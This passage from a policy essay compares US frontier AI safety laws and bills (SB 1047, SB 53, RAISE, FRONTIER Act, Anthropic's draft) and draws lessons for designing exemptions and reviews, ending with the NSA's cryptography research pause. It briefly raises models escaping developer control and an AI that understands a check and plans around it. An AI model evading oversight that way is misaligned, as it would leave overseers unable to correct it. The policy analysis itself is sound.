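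Wiener had amended the bill to meet some of these objections. In the final version, the shutdown duty covered only models that companies "directly control" (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model became responsible for the result. The original developer still had to take precautions against cheaper modifications, and stripping out a model's safeguards can cost far less than $10 million. Li's supporters therefore still had some reason to worry, but exempting open models completely would have left out one of the dangers the bill addressed.

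Wiener's broader reply was that governments usually wait for a technology to do harm and then lament it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, backed him. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told the governor in August 2024 that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic would have had to comply with the bill, so its view is evidence that at least one leading developer found the burden bearable.

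### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) hardly mentions the economic predictions. He pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and warned briefly against curtailing innovation. Otherwise he gave three reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, so the public could get a "false sense of security".
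- It took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one.
- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe.

The objection about small models is a reason to widen the bill, but the veto left models of every size unregulated. The objection about settings applies better to a program that screens job applicants than to a model that could help someone make a weapon, because that person can misuse the model whatever setting its developer intended. The request for evidence is more persuasive, although the companies held much of the evidence and had no duty to publish it.

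Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, stressed transparency and reporting, and Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to follow it, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the country.

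### The two California bills compared

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations, at any cost |
| Who has the main duties | Every developer of such a model | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Publication | Safety plan, with redactions | A report on each new model; large developers also publish a safety framework |
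| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable; ability to shut down | Large developers must follow their own framework |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and some contractors | Protects employees who work on serious safety risks |
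| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Updating the definitions | A state agency could change the compute threshold by regulation | Yearly recommendations, which legislators may ignore |

SB 53 addresses most of the earlier criticism. Its revenue threshold exempts small companies from the main duties, and it has no shutdown requirement, which might have discouraged open releases. It also sets up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster for researchers, although SB 1047 would have done that too.

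Opponents won more concessions while SB 53 was going through the legislature. A California State Assembly analysis lists several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped the outside audits that would have started in 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation.

The most important safeguard lost from SB 1047 was its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, a large developer must keep to limits it sets itself, but it can loosen them if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A fine for one violation amounts to at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model with $100 million in computing costs could have brought a $10 million fine.

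A company's revenue is also a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A new company can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything. SB 53 would require that company to report on the model and disclose serious incidents, but not to have a safety framework.

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53. The new law still covers only models above a compute threshold, regardless of where people use them. He may have thought a crude threshold was acceptable once companies only had to disclose information. If so, how demanding SB 1047's duties were mattered more to his veto than his message suggests.

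As training becomes more efficient, more of the capable models will fall below the threshold. Under the law's review clause, the state's technology department must recommend each year from January 2027 whether to update the definitions. But the department cannot change the threshold, so models below it will stay outside the law until legislators act.

### New York, Illinois and the first evidence

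New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way within a single year. The version legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The remaining differences mostly make New York's law stricter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that developers in New York must report incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also keep the state informed of who owns them, and a state agency can write detailed rules. Unlike California's SB 53, New York's law has no whistleblower provisions of its own. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a bill, SB 315, that includes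 the outside audits California had dropped.

Official evidence on how these laws work will come slowly. California's emergency services office, which receives the incident reports, does not have to start publishing anonymised totals until January 2027, and New York's law will only just have taken effect by then. The totals will also leave out some serious events, because the state laws require a report of a model being stolen, or of its developer losing control of it, only when the event causes actual harm such as death or injury.

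California's yearly review does not cover compliance costs. Several large developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53, so the law may add little to their costs. But low costs under SB 53 would not disprove the predictions about SB 1047, because SB 53 leaves out the duties that SB 1047's critics feared most.

### Attempts to override state laws

Companies that sell nationwide would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. They shortened it to five years in search of a compromise, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

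The moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a draft called the Great American AI Act. It proposed federal duties for frontier developers in exchange for a three-year override of state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI, though the Future of Privacy Forum warns that many laws do not clearly separate the two.

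The override had a sunset clause, so states could have legislated again if the federal rules proved too weak. One safety group still objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

After seven weeks of comments, Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override and strengthened the audits, as Capitol Releases describes. The revised bill is the main AI safety bill before Congress. It was introduced on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

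The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. All of them must have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The money is counted over the previous three years, and a company must pass both tests to enter a higher tier:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; report incidents within 72 hours |
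| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework; yearly audit of whether the company follows it |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Licensed evaluator, reporting at least every six months, who judges whether the safeguards are adequate |

A company that had spent $5 billion on AI but earned almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, so the bill has the same weakness as SB 53's revenue test. The bill is stricter in other respects. Developers must report a stolen model even if nobody is hurt, and the evaluators must also examine models that a company uses only internally. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a year's delay could cost up to $365 million.

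The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Evaluators would have to consider what people would lose without the model, which is what critics of precaution usually ask for. But nobody knows how to measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, so two honest evaluators could easily reach opposite conclusions.

The Commerce Department would have to review the rules for safety frameworks every year and the thresholds every two years. The bill only lets it raise the thresholds, so officials could exempt models that turned out to be harmless but could not extend the rules to smaller models that turned out to be dangerous. The European Commission can do both.

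In an emergency, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The secretary could limit the order to certain users or uses. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and any correction that would remove the danger. It would lapse after a time, and a court could set it aside.

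### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion but reverses the procedure. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. The FRONTIER Act's list of dangers also includes chemical and nuclear weapons.

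Safety advocates attacked the draft within days. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects their main objections. They objected that the court would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators, and that it would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that nothing in it requires the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

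Calvin has found a real imbalance, though it may matter less than he suggests. The department would already have to prove a risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion before the court weighed anything, so the judge could hardly overlook the danger. The length of a court case is a bigger problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that thinks the government is wrong loses business until a court agrees. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays on sale while the government makes its case. If the danger is imminent, the delay under Anthropic's draft could do far more harm.

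Anthropic's approach protects companies from a government that abuses its power. Hashim, who is otherwise scathing, accepts that a "capricious executive branch" has targeted the company. The FRONTIER Act gives the final decision to the secretary, a political appointee, who must consult the department's head of AI security but can overrule that official. A compromise would let the secretary act immediately but require a court's approval for any action lasting more than a few days.

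The draft's treatment of evaluators is harder to defend. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but need no licence, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act also lets developers pay evaluators, but an evaluator can lose its licence if models it approved prove inadequately protected.

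Both bills would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, and only Congress could strengthen the rules if they proved too weak. Hashim, however, credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

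An Anthropic spokesperson at first defended the text, saying it reflected "sensible policies" that the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints, but did not promise to drop the requirement to go to court.

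### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, describes the result as a setback for Republican plans to override state AI laws. The law firm WilmerHale, in its client advisory *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects more congressional oversight and advises AI companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new year.

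A strong federal law is still far from certain. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill must survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. Londono, who writes for the Cato Institute, hopes this will produce a modest compromise. It could equally produce no law, since Democrats have less reason to give up state laws in return for weak federal rules.

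If both houses do not pass the FRONTIER Act before the current Congress ends in early January, the bill will expire and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. The state laws continue meanwhile. From 1 January, a developer covered by both New York's and California's laws will have 72 hours to report a serious incident to New York and usually 15 days to report it to California.

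## What the cases share and how to write exemptions and reviews into AI safety rules

The state laws on frontier models are too new to show whether their exemptions and reviews work. Comparisons of AI laws don't show this either. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores the policies of seven countries and the European Union, but only on their written provisions. Anyone drafting an AI rule therefore has to learn mostly from older restrictions.

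| Case | Support for the charge of harm | Could people use an exemption? | What prompted a review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDT in the United States | Weak for malaria deaths | Yes, for public health and exports | Emergency requests | Cancellation still stands |
| DDT in KwaZulu-Natal | Strong for thousands of cases, though no law required the switch | Yes, but officials had stopped using it | An epidemic | Spraying resumed in 2000 |
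| DDT under the Stockholm Convention | Partial; nobody has counted the deaths | Yes in law, but donors often would not pay | A schedule | Exemption continues, with little use |
| German nuclear phase-out | Strong; about 1,100 deaths a year by the main estimate | No | An energy crisis | Last reactors closed in 2023 |
| Japanese reactor shutdown | Fairly strong; probably thousands of deaths from cold | Briefly, for two reactors | Safety checks on each reactor | 14 reactors back by the end of 2024 |
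| US drug approval | Partial; real losses, inflated totals | Yes, since 1992 | AIDS protests | Rule kept; exemption tightened in 2022 |
| Golden Rice | Weak for India, stronger for the Philippines | No | A lawsuit | Philippine planting halted since 2024 |
| Gene-edited crops in the EU | Nobody has measured it | Not until 2028 | A lawsuit | Lighter rules from July 2028 |
| CFC inhalers | Strong for higher prices, weak for illness | Yes | A schedule | US exemption for albuterol ended in 2008 |
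| Methyl bromide | Few allege serious harm | Yes, perhaps too easily | Yearly expiry | US critical-use exemptions ended in 2016 |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Partial; small and mostly brief losses | No | OpenAI met published conditions | Order lifted after four weeks |
| Driverless taxis | Weak for Cruise's suspension, fairly strong for industry-wide limits | In California, other companies carried on | A crash | Cruise's taxi business closed; New York's old law remains |
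| EU AI Act | Too early to test | Several, some of them self-declared | Late standards and lobbying | High-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| California's SB 1047 | Untestable | The bill never took effect | A veto | A milder law, SB 53, in 2025 |

### Patterns and exceptions

Critics of precautionary restrictions have the strongest evidence where people lost something they already depended on and the replacement was worse. In Germany, coal replaced nuclear reactors, and in KwaZulu-Natal, mosquitoes were resistant to the new insecticide. This is partly because researchers can measure such losses more easily than the loss of something that never went on sale.

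Critics who inflated the harm mostly did so by blaming a rule for everything that happened after it, as Steve Milloy did with his malaria clock. But several of their figures exaggerated a real loss that the rule's defenders preferred not to discuss.

Legal permission did not always make an exemption usable, because someone also had to pay.

Few governments reconsidered a rule on a fixed schedule. The two chemical treaties had scheduled reviews, but elsewhere an epidemic, a lawsuit, a protest or an energy crisis prompted the review. People with a visible and immediate loss, such as Philippine livestock farmers and AIDS patients, also got faster corrections.

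Two cases don't fit this pattern. Italy's order had no exemption but did little lasting damage, because it was short and OpenAI knew how to end it. Methyl bromide was subject to the same review process as CFCs, but American farms kept using it long afterward because they lacked a good substitute, which careful drafting can't provide.

### Restricting a use or a capability

The narrower a restriction is, the less harm it can do if it is mistaken. The American DDT order exempted disease control, and California suspended one taxi company rather than all of them. An AI rule can be equally narrow when people use a model on its developer's servers, because the developer can block requests for help with growing viruses and still allow all other requests.

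A dangerous ability may not be separable from a useful one. A model that can plan experiments for a vaccine may be able to plan them for a weapon, and a user can split one forbidden question into ten innocent ones. A filter strict enough to catch all ten will also block students. A compute threshold avoids this problem by ignoring abilities, but a threshold based only on the size of the main training run misses later gains. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, points out that much recent progress has come from further training after the main run and from giving models more computation when they answer.

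How strict should the rule be? Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, compares two expected costs, that of wrongly blocking something safe and that of wrongly allowing something dangerous. Suppose that there is a 5% chance that a capability is dangerous, that allowing it would then cost $30 billion, and that blocking it needlessly would cost $1 billion. The ratio is:

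(0.95 × $1 billion) / (0.05 × $30 billion) ≈ 0.63

If no test could tell safe technologies from dangerous ones, the regulator should block whenever the ratio is below one. If tests are informative, the best policy over a middle range of ratios is to wait and monitor, and better tests widen that range. Kaivanto's example of this policy is the regulatory sandbox, which limits how long a trial lasts and how many people it affects, so a mistaken approval does less harm.

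The weak point is the 5% figure. At 2%, the ratio is about 1.6, and the same reasoning favours allowing the capability. Kaivanto adds that when the public stops trusting the scientists, each interest group relies on its own guess and the middle course disappears. The method is still useful to drafters because it has to be applied to a specific measure. They can at least try to estimate what would be lost by blocking one function for one group of users, whereas nobody can estimate what would be lost by "restricting AI" in general.

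### Who grants exemptions, and how fast

The rule should name the office that grants exemptions, give it a deadline, and state what happens if it doesn't answer in time. If the request is then approved automatically, as happened with drugs in the United States before 1962, applications get through when reviewers are too busy to assess them. Automatic refusal has a different problem, because a backlog then blocks applications that nobody decided to reject.

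If a regulator doesn't answer an exemption application in time, the default outcome should depend on whether the regulator can undo a mistake. A developer can cancel access to a model on its own servers within minutes, so an unanswered application could count as provisionally approved if the applicant already holds a related licence. If the applicant would download the model, nobody could take it back, so an unanswered application should count as refused but go to a second official who must answer within days.

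Officials can meet any deadline by refusing every difficult application or by approving applications without reading them. Refusal is the more likely failure, because one bad approval is more likely to end an official's career than a hundred slow ones. Requiring the office to publish its waiting times and refusals alongside any incidents would at least make delays visible.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes that permission should last only while its conditions hold. A regulator could suspend a certificate if there was a serious incident, the evidence proved inaccurate, the system changed beyond its approved scope, or the regulator changed its own thresholds. Insurers and operators would see the suspension immediately. Withdrawing permission would then be technically easy but still politically difficult, as the FDA has found with drugs that patients believe are helping them.

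### Substitutes and baseline data

Before restricting anything, the regulator should have to write down what people will use instead and what the poorest of them will pay for it. The ozone treaty's test for substitutes left out what the poorest would pay, and uninsured asthma patients bore the cost. For AI, the substitute may be an older model. It may also be a foreign or open model with fewer safeguards, and then the restriction may only move the danger somewhere the regulator can't see. Companies are poor guides to whether a substitute is adequate, because the restricted developer will say that none is, and its competitors will promote their own.

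Developers may also shut down older models. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits, found that the notice developers promise before shutting down a generally available model ranges from none to six months. In the two cases where promise and practice could be compared, both companies gave less notice than promised. Mistral gave three months' notice for one model instead of six. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down a version of GPT-4.1 on 14 January, and gave no reason.

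Short notice can also leave no time to record a baseline of how things stood before the rule. Economists studying Italy's ChatGPT order could get one from GitHub's logs, but a regulator who tests a model today may find that it no longer exists when they want to repeat the test in a year. The rule should therefore require developers to keep a copy of the model for testing.

Data collection should start before officials announce the rule, because companies change their plans as soon as they hear of it. The regulator also shouldn't let companies choose which data to collect, because they will track their own costs more carefully than the harm the rule prevents.

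### Reviews and expiry dates

A reviewer should be able to tighten a rule as well as loosen it. If reviews can only loosen a rule, as with the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, safety groups have good reason to oppose the reviews.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for supervising AI companies, would give supervisors fixed terms, require them to declare their interests and make them wait before taking a job at an AI company. Supervisors would also have to record their decisions not to act, because bank supervisors have often failed by not using their powers. These rules won't help if the reviewing body can't afford to hire people who know how to test a model.

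A fixed date is a crude trigger for a review. It may come too early, as the AI Act's 2028 report probably will, or too late, since one new model could make a threshold obsolete in a week. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) takes a better method from aviation. The DO-330 standard, which covers the software tools used to build aircraft systems, defines which changes to a tool require a fresh approval, and the applicant has to prove that a change is harmless. The paper recommends that AI rules define in the same way what would make them out of date, and finds that none currently meets the paper's own standard.

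Xavier proposes that public agencies use both kinds of trigger. Officials would review their controls every three or six months, and "if-then" rules would tighten access automatically when a specified capability or pattern of incidents appeared. The proposal is sensible but, as Xavier acknowledges, untested. Someone would also have to measure the capability, and a developer who dislikes the result will dispute it.

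A sunset clause requires a rule's supporters to argue for keeping it, while a review clause requires critics to argue for changing it. In the ozone treaty, the exemption had an expiry date but the restriction did not. Accelerated drug approval has no expiry date.

For AI dangers that nobody could reverse, the ozone treaty's arrangement is better: the restriction stays and officials review it, while exemptions expire. An emergency order should lapse quickly, because officials issue it on thin evidence. *Who Can Say No?* proposes letting only an independent body extend such an order and giving the company a fast appeal. Rules that mainly require paperwork can also have a sunset clause, since little goes wrong if they lapse.

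Legislators may renew an expiring rule without reading it or let a good one lapse during a budget dispute. Missed reviews are a more common problem, and the law should attach a consequence to them. For example, it could suspend companies' routine reporting duties until the regulator publishes the review, which would embarrass the regulator without allowing the release of anything dangerous.

### An example with 2,000 laboratories

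Suppose a law makes developers withhold a model's advanced biology functions, such as planning laboratory work with viruses. It exempts 2,000 accredited laboratories, but each has to apply. All of them apply on the day the rule starts and go without the functions until they get an answer. With approval after 14 days or after 180, and 30 days to a month, the losses are:

2,000 × 14 / 30 ≈ 930 laboratory-months

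2,000 × 180 / 30 = 12,000 laboratory-months

If one application takes half a day to check, all of them take 1,000 working days of staff time, and clearing them within two weeks would need 100 people. With the same exemption text, if the office accepts applications three months before the rule starts, about 17 people can finish in time and the laboratories lose nothing.

These totals leave out laboratories that could make good use of the functions but have no accreditation, perhaps because they are new or in a poor country. If there are 500 of them, they lose 6,000 laboratory-months a year, however fast the office works. Within two years their loss equals the loss from the slow office, so the definition of an accredited laboratory deserves at least as much attention as the deadline.

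Three years later, a critic says that the 180-day wait delayed a vaccine by six months and caused thousands of deaths. If 100 of the laboratories work on vaccines and the functions let them work 25% faster, each laboratory would do in 180 days without the functions what it would have done in 144 days with them. It would therefore fall 36 days behind.

| | 14-day approval | 180-day approval |
|---|---|---|
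| Laboratory-months lost, all laboratories | 930 | 12,000 |
| Laboratory-months lost, vaccine laboratories | 47 | 600 |
| Delay to one vaccine laboratory's work | 2.8 days | 36 days |

The critic's figure is five times too high, and even the 36 days delayed the vaccine only if the other steps were waiting on laboratory work. If the vaccine would have had to wait for a factory or trial volunteers anyway, the delay may not have harmed patients. In a fast-moving epidemic, though, a 36-day delay could cause many deaths. The law should let a laboratory working on an outbreak start at once and complete the checks afterwards, much as a country can join the DDT register during an epidemic.

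A real regulator couldn't assume the 25%. To answer the charge, it would need records from the start:

- when each laboratory applied, when it got an answer, and what it works on
- when vaccine projects reached fixed stages, going back at least two years before the rule
- which tools each laboratory used while it waited
- how many dangerous requests developers blocked, and from what kind of user

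The blocked requests are some evidence of how much harm the rule prevented, although many will have come from curious people who were never going to build anything.

If the office can't process every application at once, it could draw lots among equally urgent ones. The laboratories that got access early would then resemble those that got it late, so comparing their progress would show how much waiting slowed them down. This could supply the missing speed figure, but with a 14-day wait, the difference would probably be too small to detect.

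### Loopholes and captured reviews

Opponents of exemptions say the exemptions grow until little of the rule remains. The early methyl bromide approvals and the AI Act's self-declared exception for harmless systems give this view some support. In the laboratory example, suppose one laboratory in a thousand lets its access leak each year. Granting 2,000 exemptions would then lead to two leaks a year. Granting only 200 would reduce that to one every five years, but 1,800 laboratories would lose the functions.

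No wording avoids that choice, though expiry dates and logs of use would make leaks easier to find. *Who Can Say No?* also recommends recording and publishing every limit on access, so that exceptions can't grow unnoticed. For dangerous biology, a public list of exempt laboratories would show thieves where to look. It would be safer to publish the number of exemptions and show the names only to auditors.

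Industry influence over reviews is harder to prevent. A company may gain millions from a looser rule, while each member of the public gains very little from a stricter one. *Who Can Say No?* says that companies under supervision "must not write the rules". But engineers from those companies help write Europe's AI standards, partly because few other people know enough to do it. Companies should be able to give evidence, in public where possible, but should not vote on the result. Government agencies need watching too, since an agency that reviews its own restriction has a reason to conclude that the restriction was right.

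### When nobody can undo the mistake

No developer can recall a model that it has published for anyone to download, whereas KwaZulu-Natal could go back to DDT and Japan could restart its reactors. If a limit on such releases lapsed for a month, the models published in that month would stay available permanently, so a sunset clause is a poor choice for this kind of rule. Blocking a harmless release for six months means losing six months of its benefits, but a mistaken release cannot be undone. This justifies stricter checks before a developer publishes a model than before it offers the same model on its own servers.

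Xavier calls the broader problem the "evidence dilemma", a term from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments may lock in a bad rule if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that waiting is the worse mistake. The United States created its aviation regulator in response to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon, but they argue that an AI system more capable than people might leave no chance to respond afterwards. They describe a scheme that would require developers to get government approval to train or release a dangerous model, though they concede that American rulemaking may be too slow to keep up.

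A serious weakness of their argument is that it could let the government keep a restriction forever. If only a catastrophe can prove the danger, no amount of safe experience could show that the restriction was a false positive. Setting triggers in advance partly solves this, because the regulator can act on a dangerous ability found in a test without waiting for victims.

*Who Can Say No?* warns that an AI system, unlike an insecticide or a reactor, may be able to understand a check and plan around it. Before loosening a rule on the most capable models, reviewers should therefore want evidence beyond a clean test result, such as incident records, inspection of how the model works, and experience with limited access.

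### Rules for specific applications only

Some critics would do without general AI rules. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American free-market think tank AEI, argues that regulators borrowed their methods from an earlier kind of AI that analysed large sets of data. It says these methods suit language models badly, and that case-by-case rules for specific applications would probably work better. According to Kaivanto, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, took a harder line in 2019, arguing that speculative worries should not hold back concrete benefits.

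Rules for specific applications have advantages. A medical regulator knows the harm a wrong diagnosis can do and can compare an AI system with doctors. A mistaken rule affects only one use, and researchers can measure the loss. The evidence on driverless taxis is unusually good because it concerns one job on the streets of a few cities.

But rules for applications such as medical devices and hiring programs don't cover a chatbot's answer to someone who asks how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and no industry regulator is responsible for that answer. The same is true of a powerful model that a company uses only internally. Application rules can deal with most everyday harms, while a few capability rules cover the catastrophic ones. AEI's objection is still a good one against any law that burdens everything a model does because of one thing it can do.

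### The pause in AI cryptography research

In late 2026 the US government restricted one kind of AI research, apparently without using any law. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and reported them to the government. On 2 December federal agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

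By then the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's secret networks, had asked the companies to stop looking for more. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the agency wanted any further work left to a small team that coordinated with it. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, adds that Google had paused too. The NSA was also considering security clearances for researchers and seeing significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

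A short pause is defensible because nobody can take back an attack method once it leaks, and organisations need time to replace their encryption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also defended the search for weaknesses, because finding them early gives defenders time to act.

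*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery itself, a distinction the pause does not make. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that nobody can assume mathematics will stay within one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the distinction is a good one regardless. Limits on publication and on customers' use would block two obvious routes to an attack and leave defenders free to work. They would not stop spies from stealing the companies' findings, which is a reason to keep some of the work in a small, secure team.

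The pause may also weaken the replacement for current encryption. Governments and companies are moving to post-quantum encryption, which relies on different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027. On 30 November, Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind the new standards. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that outside cryptographers judged the research interesting but no threat to encryption in use. If the pause covers all cryptography, the leading American AI companies can't look for flaws in the new encryption during the switch.

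Foreign competition limits how long a pause can be useful. Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments that put the leading Chinese models three to eight months behind the best closed American ones in mid-2026. One source in the Reuters story mentioned estimates of 90 days and said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, which is about two-thirds of a 90-day lead or a quarter of an eight-month one. General ability is only a rough guide to skill at breaking codes, but once foreign models can find the same weaknesses, the pause mainly holds back defenders. A 90-day order that only an independent body could extend would be better than an open-ended request.

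The NSA should not be that body, because it can benefit from unrepaired weaknesses. Soghoian, a security researcher, wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian encryption standards, to speak for the government instead.

Courts might strike down a compulsory version. Mark and Scher explain that classifying research to prevent its release would count as a "classic prior restraint", which American courts allow only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The agencies stated that the known weaknesses pose no immediate and widespread threat, though the government could argue that the next discovery might. In the 1990s the researcher Daniel Bernstein challenged the licence he needed to publish an encryption program. A district court agreed that software could be protected speech, but later proceedings left the question unsettled. An informal request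 avoids that legal fight, but it also leaves researchers with no order to appeal.

If a foreign government breaks a widely used code in 2027, critics will say the pause held defenders back, and supporters will say the attack would have come sooner without it. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact timing of their discoveries, so outsiders won't be able to tell who is right. A sealed record of what each company had found, what work it stopped and when would let an auditor examine both claims later without helping attackers now.

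The companies' foreign staff would be among the first to need an exemption. One of the Reuters sources said some foreign cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.
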